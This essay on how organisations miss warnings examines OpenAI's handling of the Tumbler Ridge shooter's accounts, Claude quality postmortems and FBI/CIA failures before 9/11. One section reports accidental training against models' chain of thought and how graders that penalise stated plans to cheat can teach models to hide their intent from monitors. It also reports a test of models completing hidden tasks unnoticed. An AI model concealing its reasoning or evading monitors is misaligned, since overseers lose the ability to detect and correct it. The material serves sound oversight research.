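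The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the reviewers applied the rule and found that the account didn't meet it, the threshold was the problem, and OpenAI has since changed it. But if they thought the account met the rule and someone senior overruled them, that person could do the same again under a looser rule.

### The second account

OpenAI already had a system for identifying people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activity, but it did not identify this user. According to O'Leary, the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. This was information friction in the strict sense, because OpenAI held both sets of conversations but no reviewer knew that they belonged to one person.

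O'Leary does not explain what OpenAI used to match the two accounts, so it is unclear whether the company could have connected them earlier. It could have found the second account at any time if the details attached to the first were enough, but if staff needed the name from the police, they could not have searched for it until February. A system for matching records also has to avoid linking the accounts of different people, so it will always miss some returning users.

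The second account might have attracted attention even without a link to the first. In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI stated that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and had recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals cover all her conversations, but some of the cautious replies must have come after the first account closed, because OpenAI also describes a run of them following an update in autumn 2025. OpenAI cites the figures to defend the chatbot's behaviour, but they also suggest that its logs contained a long series of refusals that no reviewer had connected. Many harmless people must trigger refusals too, and only OpenAI can tell how unusual 1,800 is.

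O'Leary promised stronger detection of returning users, with priority for those who pose the highest risk, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which software flags possible violence. These thresholds are separate from the one for police referral. They determine whether a person ever reads a conversation, so if they are too high, conversations that should be referred to police can go unread.

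If the system had caught the second account, OpenAI would presumably have banned it. More importantly, a reviewer would have had a reason to reopen the file from June, possibly under the newer criteria. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts to refine those criteria "several months" before the letter, which suggests that at least part of the change came before the shooting. The letter mentions no review of accounts banned under the old rule. So OpenAI may have spent the winter with a closed file that it would have referred to the police under its current rule, and the user's return was the most likely reason for anyone to reopen it.

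If the newer criteria were in force by then, linking the accounts would very probably have led to a referral, because OpenAI says the first account alone now qualifies. This is the strongest argument that information friction contributed to the missed warning, but it depends on when the newer criteria took effect and when the second account became active, and O'Leary gives neither date. The argument is weaker under the old rule, because although a banned user who returns to the same subject looks more serious, reviewers would still have needed some sign that an attack was near.

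### Records that OpenAI could not see

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), who police the town, knew the shooter for other reasons. CTV News reported that officers had visited the family home repeatedly over several years because of concerns about her mental health. They had detained her for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act. Their last contact with her was in 2025. Some years earlier, they had also seized guns from the home, but the lawful owner successfully petitioned to get them back.

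The shooter had created and shared a simulation of a shopping mall massacre, which Roblox hosted. People could open it only through a separate application for developers, and it had received seven visits. Roblox removed her account the day after the attack. Nothing in the company's statement to CTV News suggests that its staff knew about the simulation beforehand.

The table shows where each record was and what kept it from people who might have combined it with the others.

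| Record | Who could see it before the shooting | What kept it from others |
|---|---|---|
| Chats on the first account | OpenAI's reviewers | OpenAI's referral threshold |
| Chats on the second account | OpenAI, though no reviewer knew whose they were | The failure to link the accounts |
| Mental-health visits and assessments | Police, and hospital staff in some instances | The confidentiality of police and health records |
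| Seizure and return of guns | Police, the court and the guns' owner | The confidentiality of police files; courts have also sealed documents about the guns |
| Massacre simulation | Roblox and a few users of its developer application | Hardly anyone knew it existed |

In October 2026, US authorities charged a 30-year-old man from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiring to commit murder in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting. KIRO 7's *Bellingham man charged with conspiring to commit murder* (2026) reports the allegation that he was often in touch with the shooter during the six months before the attack. The FBI complaint also accuses him of advising the shooter on how to carry out the killings, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged for conspiring with Tumbler Ridge killer* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. The RCMP (2026) said they had contacted US officials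 within days of the attack, after receiving information from an online platform that the shooter used. Their statement on the arrest does not name the platform.

No single organisation held all the records, so the divide between these institutions is not information friction in the strict sense. OpenAI would not have found a police visit in its own files, however well it organised them. Someone would have had to disclose a record to an outsider, which was much easier for OpenAI than for the police. Police could hardly share a teenager's psychiatric history with a foreign software company that had noticed some disturbing chats, but OpenAI could have sent the chats to the police. O'Leary gave the company's own threshold as the reason it did not, and mentioned no law preventing it.

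OpenAI did invoke the law later, when it tried to keep the chat logs in the lawsuits sealed. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which prohibits the disclosure of users' electronic communications. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing. She ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, except conversations about making weapons and explosives. Her decision concerned court documents about someone who had died, so it does not settle what a company may tell the police about a living user.

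OpenAI promised Canadian ministers, at their request, to set up direct points of contact with the country's police. This should speed up referrals once OpenAI decides to make them, but it would not have helped in June 2025, when the company decided not to make one.

### Would the police history have led to a referral?

If the reviewers in June 2025 had seen the police history, the threat would have seemed more credible. A user who writes about shootings is more worrying if officers have repeatedly detained her for assessment and guns have been in her home. But Corley's ruling describes a user who told ChatGPT she was a minor struggling with her mental health. If she wrote this before the ban, the reviewers may already have taken it into account. The police visits would then have partly overlapped with what they knew, and the guns would have added more.

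The police history would have been little evidence that an attack was imminent. It contained past visits and a past seizure, and the shooting was still eight months away. The alleged contact with the man in Washington state falls in the last six of those months, so some of the planning may not have happened yet when the reviewers made their decision. Under the rule as worded, they would probably still have banned the account and taken no further action. The threshold explains the June decision better than the missing police records do.

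But one could reasonably argue that the history might have changed the decision, since a case that divides a dozen people is a close one. If the plaintiffs are right about what the investigators recommended, the history would also have given the investigators a stronger case against whoever overruled them. The lawsuits may help settle this by revealing how the same reviewers handled similar accounts in early 2025.

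In November the magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the shooter had made and had later advised her on it. The Canadian Press's summary gives no date for these exchanges. If the reviewers saw them in June, they had evidence that she was acquiring the means for an attack. OpenAI objects that the plaintiffs quote her conversations selectively.

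OpenAI could more realistically have joined the records by calling the police. British Columbia makes this the centre of its own lawsuit, filed in California on 21 September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Officers could then have looked up their earlier visits, and they had legal powers to act. *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Global News, 2026) explains that Canadian police may seize guns, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to think that someone's possession of them is a safety risk. A judge can then ban the person from having guns for up to five years, long enough to have covered February 2026.

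But police had already used much the same powers on this household, and the guns had been returned. The two main weapons in the attack were not among those police had seized. In the days after the shooting, police did not know where the main gun at the school had come from, and in September the RCMP commissioner was still withholding details about the firearms. If that gun reached the shooter only in the autumn, a search of the house in June would not have found it. A referral can also stall inside the agency that receives it, as one did at the FBI before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood. The call would have given police a real chance to intervene, but nobody can say how good that chance was.

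In September, OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the cases so that they could go ahead in British Columbia. It argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A court could use that argument to decide where to hold the trial, but it doesn't settle what OpenAI should have done with the chats.

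There are still no official findings on how the police handled their part. The RCMP's criminal investigation remained open in October 2026, with officers still analysing material from several digital platforms, and no inquest or public inquiry appears to have begun. *New Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (MacMahon and Holliday, 2026) reports that police applications for search warrants describe the shooter as having mental health problems and a fascination with firearms. Officers wrote the applications after the attack, so they may include more than any one officer knew in June 2025. The applications also describe early confusion over the number of attackers, because the shooter had gone by several names. For the same reason, police might have needed some care to match the chats to the right file, even if they had received them.

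### The privacy case against wider referral

A lower threshold would have caught this account, but it would also catch many people who intend no harm. In the worked example of three joined signals, a company that referred every account with a single signal would send police the conversations of 500,000 harmless people along with those of 500 dangerous ones. If police then checked their own files and used a history of police contact as the second signal, 25,000 harmless people would still remain, and police would already have received the private conversations of all 500,000.

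Some of those users would be writing fiction. Others would be unwell, and a visit from armed officers could frighten or endanger them. People who have violent thoughts and want help might stop mentioning them to a chatbot if they believed the police could read the conversation. ChatGPT recommended professional help 500 or more times to someone who was at least still talking to it.

Users can also switch to another AI service. According to OpenAI, after the run of cautious replies in autumn 2025, the shooter wrote that she disliked the new version and would switch to another AI tool, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. She seems to have left because of the replies rather than any fear of the police, but a user who expected to be reported would have at least as much reason to leave. If such users move to services that monitor less, wider referral could cause the police to miss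 some of the warnings it was meant to provide.

O'Leary defended the company's caution on similar grounds, citing the privacy of the great majority who use its tools responsibly. The privacy objection has force even though OpenAI has an interest in making it, since each referral costs money and a legal duty to make referrals would expose the company to more lawsuits.

Psychotherapists have long faced a version of this dilemma, since they keep their patients' secrets but may have a duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied having the same "special duty to warn" in its motion to dismiss, whose unredacted text became public on 7 December 2026. Unlike a therapist, who knows the patient and can judge whether a threat is out of character, OpenAI's reviewers see a stranger's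 text. But OpenAI's software and staff already examine conversations for signs of violence, so users have lost some privacy before anyone considers calling the police. A ruling for OpenAI would mean the law does not oblige it to warn anyone, but the company could still choose to make referrals, as it says it does.

The privacy objection is strongest against a rule that sends every flagged account to the police. It is weaker here because, after software flagged this account, people read it, OpenAI banned it, and about a dozen employees argued over what to do next. Accounts that get that far must be a small fraction of those that software flags. If OpenAI published how many there are, outsiders could judge how many harmless people a lower threshold would expose. When an account comes this close to being reported, asking the police whether they know the person seems to me proportionate, as long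 as there are limits on what the police may keep.

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, so that companies no longer decide for themselves. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also objects to leaving the decision to companies that profit from the product. A public rule could protect privacy as well as safety, because users would know in advance what might lead a company to report them, and legislators would have to defend the number of harmless people reported under it.

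## Faults that recurred or went unnoticed at Anthropic and OpenAI

A repeated fault is a useful test of how a company uses its records, because someone already knows what went wrong the first time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of two repeated faults. In training, software graded models on written reasoning that it was not supposed to have access to, and OpenAI later found the same fault in its own training. Claude also gave Anthropic's customers unusually poor answers for weeks in 2025 and again in 2026.

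### Accidental grading of a model's reasoning

Monitors like those OpenAI extended after the Hugging Face break-in are useful only if a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, shows what it intends to do. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can see the reasoning and marks an attempt down because the model wrote that it planned to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour but did make models hide their intent.

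Anthropic was slow to settle on a rule about training on its models' chain of thought. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, published in April 2026, training had exposed the chain of thought of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because the company had not decided whether to avoid this. By December 2025, Anthropic had added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was continuing its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

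Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed the first technical error, in which the reward signal took the model's reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes (attempts at a task). In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse, and a disproportionate number occurred late in training.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a separate and much larger error. In about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, the code that calculated rewards had access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so when Anthropic reported a tiny exposure in that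 model in February, it had missed a second one that was almost certainly far larger.

A reader's comment under Redwood's post gives a share of 7.8% for the next model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic released that model nine days after the April disclosure, so its training was probably over before anyone could apply the lesson. The share fell to about 0.1% for Opus 4.8, released on 28 May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model again attributed that 0.1% to "technical errors".

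OpenAI built software to detect when a grader can read a model's reasoning and ran it over past training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. It found that this had happened in several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. Weeks earlier, Redwood had congratulated OpenAI on seemingly avoiding the problem. Redwood had relied on how openly OpenAI's models wrote about misbehaving and on what it had heard of the staff's efforts, neither of which could rule out a small exposure.

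### How cheaply someone could have found it

Redwood argues that after the first error, Anthropic should have changed its process to at least prevent this particular fault from happening again. In its view, the second error shows that the process was inadequate. Redwood worries less about current models than about later ones, because by then AI systems will do much more of the development work and a mistake of this kind could be far more dangerous.

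It also estimates what prevention would have cost. A few hours of one person's time should have been enough to notice the fault in Opus 4.6, and a couple of weeks' work would have produced a fairly reliable check on every training task. Redwood suggests reading exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If a share *s* of episodes has the fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is

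1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

The table works this out for a sample of 100.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.8% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% | About 10% |

The sample would almost certainly have caught the large error but missed the small one. For rare faults, Redwood proposes an automated test that changes only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes.

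Someone reading an affected episode will notice the fault only if they know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. Anthropic already reviewed its training tasks before use and caught many problems, but it describes the review as a search for tasks that a model could cheat on or whose instructions did not match the reward. Redwood guesses that many groups were building tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. Redwood calls this wild speculation, though the guess would explain why nobody did such an easy check.

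The need to check for exposed reasoning was less obvious before the first error than it looks in hindsight, because it was one of a great many things that could go wrong in training, and nobody can check for all of them. By February 2026 Anthropic had much less excuse for not checking, because it had found this fault in Opus 4.6. A sweep of that model's other training tasks would probably have uncovered the larger error. How much of Mythos Preview's training this would have saved depends on how much remained.

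Anthropic would very likely have fixed the fault earlier if somebody had seen it, and the evidence for this is unusually strong. The company had a written practice against training on the reasoning, and once it knew about the fault, the share of affected episodes fell from 7.8% to about 0.1% between one model and the next. In the terms of the boiler example, this was mostly a failure to record, so a better search engine would not have helped much. Anthropic held the evidence in its code and in the text it passed to the graders, but there is no sign that anyone had written down that a grader could see the reasoning.

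Redwood says that Anthropic's argument for the safety of Mythos Preview did not depend much on readable reasoning, so keeping reasoning readable was not a top priority. If that is right, Anthropic's judgement about what mattered also contributed to these errors. Redwood does not treat them as typical of the company's safety work.

In the Alignment Forum comments on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader agreed that the process was inadequate but doubted that it had caused any harm. The reader argued that for office tasks and computer use, the grader needs to check only whether the model finished the job, so the reasoning would not affect the score. Another reader replied that a grader might well penalise a stated plan to cheat, even if its job was to judge the result. Anthropic's own report supports the second reader's argument. In it, Anthropic acknowledges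 that the reasoning sometimes reached preference models, which are AI graders that judge quality, and that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning.

Nobody knows how much difference that pressure made. Anthropic considers it plausible that it had some effect on Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets. In a test where a model has to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of runs with long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Other evidence suggests that the accident wasn't the main cause. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 was worse than Mythos Preview at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, despite nearly the same exposure in training.

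OpenAI's evidence is somewhat better. Graders gave similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of how well an outsider could monitor the model stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research thought this removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. It still worried that such tests could miss a rare but important change, such as a model no longer mentioning a goal of gaining power, and it put the chance of something like that at perhaps 3%.

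Anthropic conceded that the errors it had found in its processes, including this one, reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Finding such errors late is harmful because companies train new models partly on the reasoning of old ones. If a model has learned to leave things out, later models may learn to do the same, even after the company has fixed the grader.

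### Weeks of complaints about Claude

The poor answers of 2025 and 2026 were product faults, and no one has linked them to a dangerous act by a model. They are useful here because Anthropic publicly described how evidence from customers reached, or failed to reach, the engineers who could fix the problem.

The first account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025. The second is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, which mainly concerns Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Each describes three overlapping faults.

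| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters and errors in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty selection of the next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning repeatedly deleted in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
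| Strict word limits in Claude's instructions | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some customers got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

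Customers began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Staff knew that complaints were increasing online but had no clear way to connect them to specific recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase to that day's traffic change.

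This is a linkage failure like the one in the boiler example. Anthropic had the complaints, the test results and the dates of its own changes, but somebody had to see that they concerned the same fault. There is a strong case that seeing this sooner would have led to an earlier fix, since the company reversed changes quickly once it had identified them. But a company that updates its software constantly will have made some change shortly before almost any rise in complaints, so a matching date alone is weak evidence.

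### Privacy controls as a retrieval cost

Engineers could have tested a suspicion by reading the bad conversations, but Anthropic's privacy controls limited when and how they could do so, especially for conversations that customers had not submitted as feedback. The main obstacle to retrieving conversations was permission rather than time. Even with unlimited access, an engineer reading Sonnet 4 requests at random in mid-August would have had to open 125 on average to find one that had gone to the wrong server, and might not have recognised it.

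These controls protect customers, who put medical worries and company secrets into such conversations. Letting engineers browse freely would sacrifice a lot of privacy to find a product fault a week or two sooner. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, reviewers already had access to the conversations, and privacy was a consideration in deciding whether to pass them to the police.

Engineers can often link complaints to a cause without reading what users wrote. Suppose 100 customers complain about Sonnet 4, and each complaint records which type of server produced the answer. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, about one of the 100 complaints should come from those servers by chance. If 15 do, engineers have a strong reason to inspect those servers. Complaints on social media lack this record, which is one reason Anthropic asks people to report problems from inside its products.

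Customers can freely examine their own records. During the 2026 complaints, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 actions by the tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that this audit found Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in the audit, but that the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified.

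### Whether the second outbreak repeated the first

The 2025 faults were in the servers and the software that runs the models, while the 2026 faults were in the product built around them. But the delay had much the same causes. In 2026, as in 2025, Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, its tests at first failed to reproduce the problem, and the overlapping faults looked like general, inconsistent decline. The second postmortem does not include the share of requests affected, so the scale of the two sets of faults cannot be compared.

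In the second account, which does not mention privacy, the obstacle was that staff were not using quite the same product as customers. An internal experiment and an unrelated change to the display hid the deletion fault, which had already passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Finding and confirming the fault's cause took more than a week.

The change of 4 March needs a different explanation, because Anthropic made it deliberately and announced it to users. It made Claude reason less by default, since long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, and reversed the change only after a month. It now says it made the wrong tradeoff between speed and quality.

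The known change may also have made the hidden fault harder to see. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that executives at first attributed the problems to changes the company had made deliberately, in response to feedback and to reduce delays. From 26 March that explanation was incomplete, but it still fitted many of the complaints. Turner called this kind of distraction a decoy problem. Some customers instead suspect that Anthropic was short of computing power and was saving money at their expense. The company acknowledged to Nolan that its infrastructure was stretched, but it denies deliberately degrading its models, and both postmortems are its own account.

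In 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy. The changes to testing may well have helped, because in 2026 the company could immediately confirm that the servers and the software running the models were unaffected. It's harder to tell what became of the tools for investigating complaints. In the second postmortem, Anthropic thanks customers for the specific reports that led to the fixes but does not mention new tools for linking complaints to changes.

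Anthropic seems to have recorded the lesson but applied it too narrowly. It improved the checks on the part of the system that had failed, but a change to the product could still reach customers without an adequate test. Its 2026 promises cover much of that gap. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, every change to its standing instructions will go through a broad set of tests, and changes that might reduce quality will reach customers gradually. Several weeks of narrower testing had found no problem with the word limits before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop in performance.

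A fix can also be on record with the wrong explanation. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers noticed that Claude sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault, which then reached customers as the third problem of that summer. Making the workaround easier to find would not have helped, because the engineers already knew about it and had thought about it. They needed to know about the deeper fault, which nobody had yet discovered.

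The February 2026 disclosure about Opus 4.6 is closer to a lesson that was recorded but not used. Anthropic had published an accurate description of the fault, but either nobody searched the rest of the training for the same fault or the search missed it. OpenAI's automated check depends less on memory because it can examine every training run whether or not anyone has read about the last incident, but it will catch only the fault its engineers built it to find.

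## The FBI and CIA before 11 September 2001

Much of what is known about the AI company cases comes from the companies themselves. Official investigators had far better access to records about the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, while the FBI investigates terrorism inside the United States. Before the attacks, the two agencies had three pieces of evidence that later looked important: an FBI memo about flight students, the arrest of a suspicious student pilot, and CIA reports on two of the future hijackers.

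By late August 2001, all three had reached the same section of FBI headquarters. One of its units dealt with Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, and another with various radical Islamist groups.

### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote in a memo that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation colleges. Williams had noticed how many people of interest to the FBI in Arizona were studying aviation. He asked headquarters to consult other intelligence agencies and consider seeking visa records for such students. He addressed the memo to eight people in Washington and New York, but only three read it before the attacks, according to interviews and computer records in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005).

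The FBI's case system did not alert people to documents addressed to them. A request appeared only in the queue of the person assigned to deal with it, and everyone else had to search for their own names. An administrative assistant gave this request to an analyst in the radical groups unit, and a colleague in the bin Laden unit agreed to take it over from her. The first analyst's unit chief wanted requests closed promptly, so on 7 August she marked it closed although nobody had done the work. The colleague stuck a to-do list on her copy but was too busy with more urgent threats to start the work before the attacks.

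Any colleague who knew about the memo could have looked it up, but it was hard to tell those who didn't. Sending a document to every field office required approval from several managers, including the FBI's director, and usually took weeks.

Friction explains why no supervisor read the memo, but those who did read it were not very impressed. An agent on New York's bin Laden squad thought the theory was wrong and didn't reply. The analyst in the bin Laden unit thought the evidence was thin. Thousands of Middle Eastern men learned to fly in the United States, so flight training alone was weak evidence of a plot. Williams had marked the memo "routine" and was worried about bombs or sabotage rather than suicide pilots. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, concludes that prompt action on the memo would not have uncovered the plot but might have made the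 FBI take its next case more seriously.

### Moussaoui's laptop

On 15 August 2001, a flight school near Minneapolis called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui. He had no pilot's licence, had paid in cash and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Agents arrested him the next day for overstaying his permitted time in the country and took his laptop, but they needed a warrant to search it.

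The Minneapolis agents could seek a criminal warrant or an intelligence warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. An intelligence warrant required evidence that Moussaoui was working for a foreign power, which could be a terrorist group. French officials linked him to Ibn Khattab, a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters did not think Khattab's rebels would qualify as a foreign power. Rules known as "the wall" kept intelligence investigations apart from criminal ones, because officials feared that judges would refuse intelligence warrants meant to help a prosecution. Since the agents had opened an intelligence case, they needed permission from Washington to ask the local prosecutor about a criminal warrant.

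On 22 August, an analyst at headquarters searched the case system for "Ibn Khattab". She found the Phoenix memo, which mentioned a picture of Khattab on a suspect's wall, and printed it. She told nobody, and later could not specifically remember reading it. These details became public when the Justice Department released the Moussaoui chapter of its Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006). The analyst was the second of the seven analysts in the radical groups unit to handle the memo. Their unit chief, who was dealing with the dispute over Moussaoui's laptop, was the memo's first addressee but had never heard of it.

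The search found the memo, but its warning was then missed. The analyst was looking for proof that Moussaoui belonged to a recognised group, and she later supposed that she had found nothing in the memo to strengthen his link to Khattab. She seems to have judged the memo by the narrow legal question she was working on, for which it was of little use.

Four FBI lawyers had advised on the warrant without seeing the memo. Three said afterwards that they would have responded differently had they seen it, including two who said they would have taken the case to the Justice Department office that applied for such warrants. Hindsight bias may have shaped these answers. But one of the lawyers recalled asking the analyst at the time whether the FBI knew of anyone sending people to the United States for flight training. If she remembered correctly, she was looking for the information in the memo before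 anyone knew the outcome.

The lawyers did not have the memo. None of them had read the 26-page report from Minneapolis either, because the supervisor handling the request briefed them aloud, beginning with his own view that the evidence was too weak. He and his colleagues also tended to dismiss each suspicious fact separately instead of considering them together.

Even a warrant might not have revealed the plot. When agents searched Moussaoui's belongings after the attacks, they found no plans, names or addresses that linked him directly to the hijackings. The 9/11 Commission thought publicity about his arrest might have derailed the plot. It also identified two pieces of evidence that would have ended the dispute over the warrant. A convicted terrorist already cooperating with investigators recognised Moussaoui from training camps in Afghanistan, and British intelligence reported on 13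 September that he had attended one. The FBI received both only after the attacks, so a better search of its own files would not have found them.

### The two hijackers the CIA had identified

In January 2000, the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected al-Qaeda operatives in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a US visa. In March it learned that one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles in January. The two men lived in San Diego under their real names and stayed for a time in the home of an FBI informant. Nobody put them on the State Department's terrorist watchlist until 24 August 2001.

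Someone at the CIA drafted a report to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa, but the agency never sent it. Another CIA cable nevertheless stated that the FBI had the information, according to the table of contents of the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's review. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of the review, says that investigators did not come across the draft's title until February 2004, when they saw it in a list of CIA documents that FBI staff on loan to the agency had opened.

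FBI staff on loan to the CIA could read internal CIA cables that other FBI agents could not. One tried to read every cable that reached the CIA's bin Laden unit but found the volume overwhelming. Another did not think reading them all was his job. The loans gave the FBI access to the cables but did not make anyone responsible for noticing the information the FBI needed.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 CIA officers knew of reports on the two men in 2000, according to a newspaper summary reposted by Mideastweb. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened the March cable, but the unit's desk officers did not follow a case from beginning to end as an FBI agent would. The officer who had handled the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved to other work when the CIA lost track of the men.

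On 11 June 2001, people who each had different information met in New York to discuss the bombing that had killed 17 sailors aboard the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen the previous October. An analyst from FBI headquarters showed surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur to the agents investigating the bombing.

| Person at the meeting | What they knew or could look up | Why it went no further |
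|---|---|---|
| CIA analyst | Mihdhar had a US visa, Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, and a source had linked Mihdhar to an organiser of the *Cole* bombing | Nobody asked, and he believed he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information |
| Analyst from FBI headquarters | Intercepted communications linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility | The reports could not go to criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission |
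| New York agents | They knew the facility from an earlier case | They had not heard of Mihdhar's link to it |
| FBI analyst on loan to the CIA | She could search the CIA's cables | She had not yet looked into the matter |

The agents asked why someone had taken the photographs but got no useful answer. Two days later, Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

That summer a CIA official asked the FBI analyst on loan to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She found the record of Mihdhar's visa on 24 July, the day she started, but did not reach the cable about Hazmi's flight until 21 August. The next day, immigration officials told her and the headquarters analyst that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist two days later.

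The FBI started looking for the men as soon as someone there understood the record. Because this happened before the attacks, it is the best evidence in the case of what the FBI would have done had it known earlier. If the CIA had sent its draft in January 2000, the FBI would have had twenty months to find the men instead of about three weeks.

But headquarters marked its search request "routine", which gave the New York office 30 days, and the job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. A more experienced agent on the *Cole* case asked to help, but the headquarters analyst told him that the wall prevented it. He replied angrily that "someday someone will die". According to the 9/11 Commission, she had misunderstood the rules, which allowed him to look for Mihdhar as part of the existing *Cole* investigation. People who misread a rule in this way can withhold a record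 that the rule allows them to share.

The Commission thought that with more effort and some luck, agents might have found the two men and could then have detained them. Information friction therefore quite likely deprived the government of a real chance to disrupt the plot. The argument is much weaker for the other two strands. Connecting all three strands would also have required imagination, because neither hijacker appeared in the Phoenix memo. The acting head of the FBI's bin Laden unit heard about the memo in mid-August and about the search for Mihdhar later that month, and apparently saw no connection.

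### The dispute over why warnings fail

Senior officials received many general warnings in 2001. The president's daily intelligence briefing contained more than 40 articles about bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September. Most of the threats that summer seemed to concern targets abroad, and few included a time, place or method. An article on 6 August warned that bin Laden was determined to attack inside the United States. President Bush later said he had read it as a historical account, and his national security staff held no meeting to discuss it.

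The political scientist Richard Betts had described this kind of failure in 1978, in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. He argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the leaders who received the intelligence usually made worse mistakes than the people who collected or analysed it. The evidence is ambiguous, so leaders interpret it according to what they already expect. He concluded that some failures are inevitable even with reforms, because each reform has a drawback. If analysts warn more readily, for example, they raise more false alarms, and leaders learn to ignore their warnings.

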